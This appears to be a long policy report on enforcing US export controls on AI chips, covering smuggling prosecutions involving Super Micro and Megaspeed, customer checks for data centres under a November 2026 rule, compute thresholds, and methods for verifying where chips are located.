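Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use the machines and to accept in-person inspections. According to GZERO Media, Nvidia and Super Micro, a US server maker and one of the largest buyers of Nvidia's high-end chips, often left the checks to local salespeople, who had an incentive to sell. A salesperson who reports missing servers puts future orders at risk and may have to explain why they approved the earlier ones. The polluting plants in Gujarat at least had to hire an outside auditor, but here the sellers checked their own sales.

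Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers, according to GZERO Media, citing the *New York Times*. US prosecutors charged Benlin Yuan, an executive at a Virginia company with a Beijing-based owner, with helping to recruit inspectors for mislabelled chips and telling them not to reveal that the chips were going to China. Covering Katy News reported no plea from him.

The Bureau can make its own visits, which it calls end-use checks, either before granting a licence or after delivery. But in 2025 it had only one export control officer, the official who normally makes these visits, for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Even visiting a different site every working day, that officer could have made only about 250 visits a year, and these would have had to cover every controlled product, not just AI chips. Embassy staff and agents from the United States can help,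 but they have other work. The officer also needs the host government's cooperation to enter a site.

More visits would help only if inspectors looked closely enough. Counting boxes in a warehouse doesn't show what is in them. Matching serial numbers is better, though it mostly verifies the labels. Switching on a sample of servers would be much harder to fake, but it takes time, power and someone who knows what the machines should do. The Super Micro case concerns this weakness in superficial inspections.

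### Super Micro and OBON

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The account below comes from the charges unless stated otherwise.

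According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the machines in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. None of those involved had a licence to do this.

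Prosecutors allege that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They also say that "massive quantities" went there over the whole period, but they give no total in their press release. News reports often describe this as a $2.5 billion smuggling scheme, but that figure covers all the servers Company-1 allegedly bought.

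As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of managing access during the audits, arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data centre space.

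Prosecutors say the defendants and their associates also set out thousands of non-working replicas for the compliance team to inspect, including at an audit in August 2025. When the Commerce Department came to check the servers in December, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas and put serial-number labels on them. Surveillance cameras recorded this, and prosecutors published the images. The press release describes it as an attempt to pass the inspection, so it isn't clear whether the government's inspectors were deceived. The company's auditors may have been, since the replicas were still in use four months after their visit.

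The defendants are at very different stages:

- Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break the export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. This settles his own guilt on those counts.
- Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*.
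- Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) states that the company is not a defendant. The company says the three defendants deceived it, and in August 2026 it announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. It also dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policy. Gerut notes, however, that an earlier internal inquiry, in 2024, reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion. The timing in the charges suggests that the scheme was already under way by then, and a review of 11 transactions could easily miss it, especially if the paperwork was in order. A federal grand jury and the Securities and Exchange Commission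 have demanded documents from Supermicro, and authorities in Taiwan detained four of its employees for questioning in July.

The indictment doesn't identify Company-1. In May 2026 Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, named it as OBON, a Bangkok company, and named the Chinese technology company Alibaba as one of several final customers. The Star carried the report as *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), which describes OBON as central to Thailand's national AI effort. Quartz noted at the time that US authorities had not publicly accused either company of wrongdoing. According to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*, Alibaba denies any business relationship with OBON or Super Micro and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres.

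The reports about OBON started an argument over what counts as a red flag. Officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data centre space it would have needed, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. Nvidia replied, in a statement carried by Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was an opportunity for America, and that a start-up can use servers as assets to raise money for data centre space.

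Nvidia has a point that a new cloud company has to buy some of its equipment before it is fully running, but the obvious next question is where the servers are in the meantime. AI servers lose value quickly, so a buyer that leaves thousands of them in a warehouse either is badly run or has another plan. Super Micro's compliance team apparently did ask about space, if prosecutors are right that Chang helped produce false leases in response. A call to the landlord might have exposed them.

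The case also doesn't fit the usual model, in which a company decides whether to evade the rules. Super Micro's compliance department was trying to do its job, and the company faced large losses if the scheme came out. The people accused of getting round that department worked in sales and business development, or alongside those who did. A heavy penalty for the company does less to deter an executive who gains personally from the sale and expects the company to pay the fine, although Liaw himself faces up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

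### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore-based cloud company that bought Nvidia servers, so Nvidia had to question it as a customer, and Megaspeed had to know who was using its machines. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that it began as a spinoff of a Chinese gaming company. In 2023 it joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme, which gave it priority access to new technology, and named Alibaba as one of its "anchor partners".

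Before the November 2026 rule, a company in China could often lawfully rent chips in a data centre elsewhere, so having Chinese customers doesn't show that Megaspeed smuggled anything. US investigators suspect it of sending the servers themselves to China without a licence, which was illegal. GZERO Media mentions an allegation that some of Megaspeed's servers ended up at a technology company in Shanghai.

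The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and the following month Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. The government first acted publicly 17 months later, on 23 November 2026, when it added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. These were its first additions since October 2025, according to The Korea Times's *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

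The delay mattered because a private no-sell list binds only the company that keeps it. Until November, resellers with Nvidia servers in stock had no official notice to refuse Megaspeed, so it could have bought from them after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

The listing also required the Bureau to find only a "significant risk" of the companies being or becoming involved in diversion, not that they were guilty of it. Reports differ on who the other six companies are. The Free Press Journal repeats a description of them as widely seen as Megaspeed affiliates, while Eastland and Diaz identify one as a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denies ever diverting restricted chips. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

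Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would have little effect. It lacks a footnote that the Bureau had used in earlier listings to cover foreign-made goods, and most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, the Bureau rejected this reading and said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made. The Bureau seems to be right about the most advanced chips, because the separate worldwide rule already covers them. The missing footnote could still matter for less powerful ones.

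Singapore's part in the case is limited. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the country doesn't enforce American export controls but doesn't want companies to use it to get around them, and that the chips Megaspeed bought never entered Singapore. US and Singaporean officials inspected the company's premises together in 2025 and questioned a former executive. *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*, in The Korea Times, reports that Singapore did not find enough evidence to charge her but barred her from returning. Singaporean authorities are still investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations when buying servers, and whether servers shipped to Malaysia then went elsewhere.

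By early December 2026 neither country had announced criminal charges against Megaspeed, although the US Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation. Nobody has yet proved in court that the company sent chips to China, or that Nvidia knew of any diversion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips.

Nvidia has tightened its procedures during these investigations. Chen (2026), in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*, described stricter checks on servers in July. Nvidia later formed an export control committee and said it would hire three compliance and security officers who report to the chief executive, continue its site visits and require some data centres to use a tool that verifies chips' locations. It also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with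 its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Making compliance independent of the sales department should help, although the officers will still work for a company that profits from each sale.

### How many chips get through

The public cases are a natural place to start, but they differ a good deal in how firmly anyone has established the facts.

| Case | Value involved | Status |
|---|---|---|
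| Hsu and Hao Global | $160.8m bought or sought, about $50m reached China | Both pleaded guilty |
| Super Micro associates | $2.5bn bought by Company-1, at least $510m allegedly diverted in spring 2025 | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant a fugitive in March 2026 |
| Taiwanese server case | About $40m (74 servers) | Charges in August 2026 |
| Greg Lui | $300m of servers | Arrested in 2026 |
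| Megaspeed | No official figure | Under investigation |

The 74 servers in the Taiwanese case were worth about $540,000 each. At that price, Company-1's $2.5 billion would have bought around 4,600 servers, or 37,000 chips if each server held the usual eight. The $510 million that prosecutors specifically describe as diverted would have bought about 7,500 chips. Prices vary between models, so these estimates could be far off, but 4,600 servers is consistent with the allegation that the defendants needed thousands of replicas.

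In a 2025 report, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, including those nobody detected, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because direct evidence is scarce and small changes in assumptions about undetected smuggling greatly change the total, so the central figure is best treated as an informed guess.

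Demand in China offers another way to estimate smuggling. Bloomberg found operators in western China building dozens of data centres that could house 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors. According to its sources, US officials now think that China has already smuggled in at least that many. However, the operators may not have obtained the chips they hope to install. Nvidia argues that Chinese buyers have less need to smuggle now that domestic chips, such as Huawei's, have improved.

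High chip imports into Southeast Asia don't prove that chips are being smuggled to China, because data centres in the region can serve Chinese customers without the chips leaving. Daniel Remler, who used to lead AI policy at the State Department, has said he never got a straight answer on how the region could absorb so many chips without serving customers in China. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. Finding Nvidia chips in China doesn't prove smuggling either, since the Commerce Department has approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced American chips to Chinese buyers. Those include the H200, which Hsu was smuggling in 2024 and 2025.

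Nvidia has responded to the larger estimates by saying that the diversion in court cases comes to under half a percent. Even if this is right, the figure includes only the diversion that investigators found and prosecutors chose to bring to court. Suppose the known cases cover 40,000 smuggled chips. If investigators catch half of all smuggled chips, the true total is 80,000, but if they catch a tenth, it is 400,000. Nobody can tell from the court cases which total is closer, because the detection rate is unknown.

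Detected cases therefore give a minimum for the amount of smuggling, and only if the allegations in them are true. That minimum is fairly low based on what defendants have admitted so far, but it could rise a great deal if Liaw's trial establishes where Company-1's servers went. The cases give no maximum, and the true amount is probably well above what has been proven. Small shipments with good paperwork are less likely to attract attention than a company with thousands of servers and nowhere to install them. With so few inspectors, the Bureau also has little chance of finding such shipments unaided.

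### Paying informants

Smuggling servers on a large scale takes many people to place the orders, repack the machines, book the freight and deal with the auditors. Any of them could tell the Bureau more than a warehouse visit would. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would require the Bureau to set up a programme to reward people who report export-control violations, and would protect them against retaliation.

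Rewarding informants raises the amount a smuggler must pay to keep people quiet. In the earlier hypothetical example, the reseller stood to gain $10 million from a diversion and faced a $15 million fine. If an informant received 20% of the fine, each person who knew about the scheme could earn $3 million by reporting it. Matching that offer for four people would cost the reseller $12 million, more than it would gain. Smugglers would have to involve fewer people or trust them more, and either would make it harder to move thousands of servers.

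Rewards would probably work less well against a shell company, because the informant's reward is a share of a fine that the company may not pay. American protections against dismissal also do little for a warehouse worker in Thailand or a driver in Taiwan, where many of the people with direct knowledge are likely to be. Some tips would be mistaken or malicious, so the Bureau would need staff to sort through them. Even so, an officer's time is much better spent investigating a specific tip than inspecting warehouses chosen more or less at random.

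The Senate passed an amended version of the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. The House received it the next day and held it at the desk without sending it to a committee, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). That was the last recorded action as of June, and the bill still needed a House vote and the president's signature to become law. In late November, Gulf News reported that bipartisan export-control bills were on track to be attached to the annual defence legislation, but it did not name this one.

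## Data centres that must know who rents their chips

A company that cannot buy AI chips may still be able to rent them. Its engineers connect to a data centre in another country, upload their code and training data, train a model on the chips and download it. The chips stay in the data centre, so the evidence of who used them is in the operator's customer accounts.

The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This advice mattered much less before developers began training valuable models on rented chips.

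Unlike a chip seller, a data centre operator can cut off its customer after the deal is done. Proposals to make data centres check their customers are meant to use this control.

### Bank-style checks for compute

Egan and Heim (2023) made an early proposal for customer checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The US government would require companies that rent out large amounts of compute to check their customers as banks do. The government and industry would agree on a compute threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers, and revise it as the technology changed. Above it, providers would verify identities, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

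Egan and Heim saw the scheme both as a way to close the rental gap in export controls and as a more precise tool than those controls. A ban on selling chips to a country affects its hospitals as well as its weapons laboratories, whereas a provider can allow one customer a limited amount of compute and refuse another. They recognised that the scheme would need support from other governments, since a customer turned away by an American provider could go to a foreign one.

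In 2024 Heim and colleagues broadened the proposal into four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. The November 2026 rule depends heavily on record keeping, because sellers have to obtain information about a data centre's customer checks. Data centres are also expected to verify ownership, although much of the information comes from the customers. As enforcers, they have to either get a licence or limit a restricted customer's access once it passes the threshold. The rule's customer checks do little to secure models against theft.

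The US government tried to introduce customer checks before the November rule. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and the people who ultimately owned them, and make their foreign resellers do the same. The cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the proposal when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025. An order Trump had signed in 2021 still supported the identity checks, but the proposal seems to have gone no further.

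Congress considered a different approach, which was to give the Bureau explicit power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do this, the Remote Access Security Act, by a large majority in mid-January 2026, Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The Bureau had backed the bill, but it had not become law by November.

### Which rentals need a licence

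The Bureau's existing powers cover exports, re-exports and transfers of goods within a foreign country, so its rule regulates chip rental indirectly. Under section 744.24 of the export regulations, which contains the new licence requirement, an operator that later switches to serving restricted companies above the threshold is treated as transferring the chips and needs a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that this applies even if the chips stay in the same building with the same operator.

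A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo. China is the main concern, but the list in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also includes Cambodia, Haiti, Lebanon and Nicaragua. The location of the office that signs the contract doesn't matter, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is restricted. WilmerHale found no exception to the rules for data centres that US companies operate abroad.

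The rule also covers indirect access. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the Bureau's explanation of the rule extends it to an unrestricted customer that uses the data centre to train models for a restricted company, helps to train them or provides models to it. It makes sense to cover help with training, which is an obvious way round a ban on renting, but providing models is a much broader category. For example, a European developer might rent 2,000 chips in Norway and sell access to its chatbot to businesses around the world, including a manufacturer in Guangdong. Producing the chatbot's answers for that manufacturer may take only a tiny part of the chips' capacity. It isn't clear how the Norwegian operator should calculate that part, or whether the Bureau would expect it to try.

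A data centre may provide compute to a restricted company without a licence if the company uses it only for a commercial recommender system, which ranks or suggests products and content, and the exporter reports the arrangement. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that recommendations for shoppers or social media users do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption excludes systems that generate new content. It relies heavily on the customer's description of its work, because a recommender system and a chatbot can run on the same chips.

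The rule requires a licence, and the Bureau will consider applications case by case, so it could approve a rental by a Chinese carmaker and refuse one by a military supplier. Until it has decided some applications, data centres can only guess which rentals it will approve.

### The older control on majority users

The Bureau also claims that a different control already covered some rentals. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. Many companies thought this meant an entity that would receive the chips. According to Holland & Knight, the Bureau now says the phrase always covered chips for a data centre where a restricted company was the exclusive or main remote user, taking more than half of total compute.

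The two controls can produce different results for the same customer. In the examples below, the customer is a restricted company and all the chips are Nvidia H100s.

| Data centre | Chips the customer rents | More than half of capacity? | More than 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 chips | 400 | Yes (67%) | No (6.3 million) |
| 10,000 chips | 1,000 | No (10%) | Yes (15.8 million) |
| 10,000 chips | 500 | No (5%) | No (7.9 million) |

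The older control therefore reaches small data centres that exist mainly to serve one Chinese customer, which the new threshold would miss. It also exposes exporters to penalties for sales they may have thought lawful. The Bureau tells companies to submit a voluntary self-disclosure if they broke the older control under its current interpretation. Morrison Foerster call the Bureau's claims about past deployments contestable, and the claims seem hard to reconcile with the 2009 and 2014 opinions. Exporters could reasonably object to disclosing conduct that the Bureau had appeared to allow.

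This could make the checks less reliable. A data centre that fully answers a seller's questions may provide evidence that it or the seller broke the rules in the past, so both have a reason to keep their inquiries narrow.

### Counting to 12 million

The new threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12 million, summed over all the chips that restricted companies have access to. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and multiplying by 8 gives it a TPP of 15,832. It therefore takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold.

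Counting in TPP lets the same limit apply to different chips. National Law Review calculated the equivalents for several products.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 chips |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
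| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 95 such servers need roughly one megawatt before cooling. In May 2025 the Bureau advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The new limit is also less than half what the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import each year without a licence.

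In 90 days at 40% of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly seven times the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and about a tenth of outside estimates for GPT-4 (2023). The threshold therefore seems to allow research, specialised models and a fair amount of everyday use, but it would seriously slow down a company trying to train a leading model.

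A threshold set in TPP can only slow a customer down, because TPP measures the speed of the chips and not how long the customer has them. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays under the threshold, although it gets as many chip-hours as one that rents 8,400 for a month. However, its model may be out of date by the time it is ready. A limit on total chip-hours would treat the two companies alike, but the data centre would have to keep a running total for each customer, and the authority would have to decide when to reset it.

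Operators can't avoid the limit just by spreading a customer's chips across several of their own buildings, because the rule adds up access across "linked data centres". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes these as facilities on a physical or digital network that lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. If a restricted company uses 500 H100s at each of two linked sites, its total is 1,000 and the operator needs a licence. If the sites weren't linked, each 500 would be counted separately.

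Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think it is unclear whether the rule requires data centres to add up the chips rented by separate customers. If it does, 95 unrelated Chinese start-ups renting one eight-chip server each would put a data centre over the threshold. If it doesn't, each start-up could rent up to 757 H100s. Adding up customers would make the rule much harder to evade, but operators would have to investigate the owners of even their smallest customers. Companies already have to comply, but they can raise the issue in comments until 19 January 2027.

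### The February deadline

Data centres that already served restricted companies when the rule came out do not have to disconnect them at once. An operator providing a "significant" volume of compute has until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. An application still pending on that date would not be enough. The rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, though WilmerHale think the Bureau probably means the 12 million threshold.

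The Bureau of Industry and Security says an operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This threat matters more to an operator that plans to buy more chips. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, a customer renting 1,000 chips pays about $17.5 million a year. An operator that hopes to buy 20,000 more chips would be foolish to risk that purchase for this revenue. One that has filled its building and expects to run the same chips until they wear out has less to lose, though it may still need spare parts and could face whatever penalties the Bureau can impose from abroad.

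The timetable could also cause trouble for operators that want to comply. A data centre has to find out who ultimately owns each customer, work out how much compute each one can use, and then wait for a decision from an agency that may receive many applications at once. The data centre's existing contracts may not entitle it to this information. It may have to pay damages if it cuts off a customer too early, but it may miss the deadline if it waits for the customer to answer. As of early December 2026, nobody knew how quickly the Bureau would decide on applications.

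### When the data centre will not answer

A data centre's failure to answer is more serious for the seller than an ordinary red flag. Unless the seller resolves it, the rule presumes that the seller knows the chips are going to a prohibited use. The Bureau would need to show only that the seller had too little information, not what the seller noticed or deliberately ignored. The seller can overcome the presumption, for example by getting the ownership records from another source, but it must now do the work and bear the risk.

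The presumption is much less effective against false answers. If a customer conceals its Chinese parent on the data centre's ownership form, the records that the data centre passes to the seller will also be false. A data centre that knows about the parent can conceal it too, and now has more reason to give a convincing false answer than to refuse to reply.

A seller could itself ask how the data centre expects to pay for its chips and whether the declared customers plausibly need that much compute. If three small local firms supposedly rent 5,000 chips, for example, the seller should ask what the firms use them for. But these questions are most likely to expose careless liars.

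### Hidden owners, resellers and split orders

A restricted company could disguise its rental as a permitted one in several ways. Some are harder than others for a conscientious data centre to detect, and an operator that doesn't want to detect them can overlook them all.

Shell companies are the most familiar way around these checks. Checking a passport or a company registration is fairly easy, but the registration may name a local director who acts on someone else's instructions. To deal with this, the rule tests for direct and indirect ownership or control, which the Bureau says is meant to stop companies avoiding it through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Control is a better test than ownership because a parent can direct a company through loans or contracts without owning most of its shares, but it's also much harder to prove from documents. Banks have looked for hidden owners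 for decades, with larger compliance departments than data centres have and close government supervision, and still miss many of them.

US policy on ownership has been uneven too. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a separate rule that extended its restrictions on listed foreign companies to affiliates at least half owned by them, but it suspended the rule two months later. The Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. A data centre must therefore look for hidden Chinese parent companies under the remote-access rule while a broader ownership rule for listed companies is suspended.

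Resale makes it harder for an honest operator to know who is using its chips. Many cloud companies own no buildings and rent chips in bulk from data centres, then rent them out again by the hour. A data centre's records might show a single customer in Singapore with 3,000 chips, even though that customer serves several hundred users. The rule covers access through such intermediaries, so data centres may need contracts that require a reseller to screen its users, pass on the results and accept audits. But each added layer of resale makes the information less reliable. A reseller may also refuse to share its customer list with a data centre that could approach those customers directly.

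Splitting an order among unrelated data centres is probably the hardest tactic for operators to detect. If a restricted company rents 600 H100s from each of five operators, it has 3,000 chips, nearly four times the threshold. Each operator could identify the customer correctly and still see an amount below the limit. None of them has done anything wrong, and they can't add up the total without sharing customer information with their competitors.

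Splitting rentals across data centres is likely to be a bigger problem for controls on using models than for controls on training the largest ones. Chips training one large model have to exchange results constantly, so connections between distant sites can slow them down. Answering users' queries is much easier to divide, because each site can run its own copy of the finished model. For both kinds of control, an authority could have data centres report every restricted customer above a much lower threshold, such as 100 chips, and add up the reports itself. This would catch customers that use their own names, but not those that use a different shell company at each site.

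### Data centres in the United States

A Chinese company may also be able to rent chips in the United States. The rule controls exports and movements within foreign countries. Chips in a Virginia data centre have not been exported, so, as the National Law Review points out, the rule as written does not cover compute rented from them. Other laws, including financial sanctions, still prevent some foreign companies from becoming customers.

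Without the customer checks proposed in January 2024, a data centre in Johor may have to investigate a Chinese customer more thoroughly than one in Virginia does. This is an odd result for a rule meant to keep American computing power from restricted companies. Data centres in the US are somewhat less worrying because officials can demand their records, search them with a warrant and prosecute their managers. But those powers help only if officials know which customer to ask about, and the proposed checks would have been the obvious way to find out.

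The difference probably reflects the limits of the Bureau's legal powers more than a judgement about risk. Explicit authority over remote access, like that in the House bill, would give the Bureau a firmer basis for treating the two data centres alike. For now, customers that foreign data centres turn away may move to American ones. Some officials might prefer that, because the chips would at least be within reach of a US court.

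### What an operator can see

A data centre operator can learn a good deal about its customers without reading their code or data.

| What the operator can observe | What it can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and payment details | Who signed and which account paid | Who owns or directs the customer |
| Number of chips and hours rented | The most computation the customer could have done | How much it actually did |
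| Power use | Whether the chips were busy | What they were computing |
| Volume and timing of network traffic | Whether chips were working together or answering outside requests | What the traffic contained and who was really at the other end |

Training and inference usually look different in these records. In a typical large training run, hundreds or thousands of chips work at a steady high rate for weeks and exchange far more data with each other than with the outside world. Inference usually involves smaller groups of chips that respond to a stream of outside requests, so activity may rise in the daytime and fall at night. Newer training methods that have a model generate many practice answers look more like a mixture of the two. A customer that wanted to mislead the operator could also change its pattern of use, though this would slow its work somewhat.

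The operator can estimate how much computation a customer does from chip-hours. A customer that rents 700 H100s for 90 days has 1.5 million chip-hours. That is about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations if the chips run at 30% of their maximum speed, and about 2.7 × 10²⁴ at 50%. Readings from the chips would narrow the range, but the operator may not have access to them.

How much a data centre operator can see depends on what it rents out. If it provides a complete cloud service, it manages the software that assigns jobs to chips and can record when each job ran. If it rents out whole servers, the customer controls most of that software. In colocation, the customer brings its own servers and rents only space, power and cooling, so the operator may see little more than an electricity meter and a network cable. A rule based on the records of a large cloud company will require some operators to provide information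 they have never had.

The operator cannot tell from these observations what a model is for. A run that designs missiles can have the same power use and traffic as one that designs medicines. The operator also cannot tell whether the customer is training a model for itself or for someone else, a distinction that matters under the November rule. Finding out would require inspecting the work itself or obtaining technical proof of what the chips computed.

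The operator knows almost exactly how many chips a customer rents, because it charges for them, but that number is the part of the rule least often in doubt. The operator is much less certain who ultimately owns the customer and whom the customer serves. More precise meters would not reduce that uncertainty, so an authority that wanted to strengthen the rule would do better to spend money on ownership investigators.

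### The privacy objection

Customer checks reveal information that companies have good reasons to keep private. A list of who rents how many chips shows which companies are expanding, which may be about to release a new model and which have run out of money. Under the November rule, some of this information goes to the data centre's chip supplier, which may be a commercial rival. Nvidia, for example, invests in several cloud companies that compete with its other customers. Foreign companies may also object to telling the US government who their business partners are, particularly if the data centre isn't American either.

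The usual reply is that the checks cover identity, ownership and the amount of compute, not the customer's code or data. They also apply mainly to large customers. At $2 per chip-hour, 758 H100s cost about $1.1 million a month, and a business that spends this much can hardly expect to remain anonymous to its supplier when banks ask similar questions of people with far less money.

This works fairly well for large direct customers, but less well for small ones. If operators have to count all their restricted customers together, they need to know who owns every company that rents even a single server. Resale extends the checks to users who may not know which data centre they are using. Small customers can therefore have to identify themselves even under a threshold that looks generous to them.

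An outside auditor could reduce this exposure by examining the data centre's customer list and telling the chip seller only whether any restricted company was above the threshold. The seller would learn less about its rivals, and the Bureau could still see the names if it had grounds to investigate. A properly chosen auditor's report would also be more reliable than the data centre's own summary. If the data centre chose and paid the auditor, however, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did, the audit would protect customers' privacy but give the Bureau very little information.

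## Checking where chips are

A data centre could screen its customers perfectly and still have sent half its chips to China. Somebody therefore has to check where the chips are, and the authority needs a reason to believe the result.

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared ways of checking where chips are in a 2026 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about the results. The researchers wanted a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, this means that someone other than the chip's holder can confirm the result, the result is precise enough to tell a permitted place from a forbidden one, it is hard to fake, and the authority can repeat the check for as long as the chip matters.

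Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification, which times signals to and from a chip, met all four criteria. The table's second-to-last column gives examples of how someone might cheat, and the last column gives the Center's verdicts.

| Method | How it works | How a holder could cheat | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits and examines the chips | Bring chips back for the visit, or show fakes | Yes |
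| Mail-in inspection | The holder posts chips to an inspector | Post them from somewhere else | No |
| Video inspection | An inspector watches the site on camera | Stage the scene or generate false video | No |
| Inventory management tool | Software lists the chips on a network | Alter the software or its output | No |
| Satellite positioning | The chip works out its position from GPS signals | Broadcast false signals | No |
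| Network-based location | The verifier infers a position from nearby networks | Route traffic through another country | No |
| Ping-based verification | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Steal the chip's secret key | Yes |

The rejected methods all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. GPS, for example, can place a device within about three metres in good conditions, but the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, estimates that faking a signal can cost as little as $200. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* adds that satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data centre.

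Internet addresses are easy to collect, but they don't reliably show where a chip is. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia graphics processors on addresses that appeared to be in China, including 32 of the very advanced B300, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Lava warned that the processors might be elsewhere, with only their traffic passing through China. A smuggler could likewise make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia by routing its traffic through Malaysia.

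Video inspections are cheaper than visits, and an auditor who directs the camera can ask to see a particular rack without notice. However, Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, points out that a holder could stage the scene or use AI to produce a synthetic feed. A mail-in inspection shows that the holder still has access to the chip, but not where the chip was before it was mailed.

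### How many chips an inspector must check

An inspector doesn't need to examine every chip to have a good chance of discovering a loss. Let m be the share of chips missing and n the number that the inspector checks at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − m of finding a chip in its place, so the probability that all n are there is (1 − m)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one missing is therefore

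1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are missing, 59 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If a smaller share is missing, it takes many more checks to have the same chance.

| Share of chips missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one missing |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

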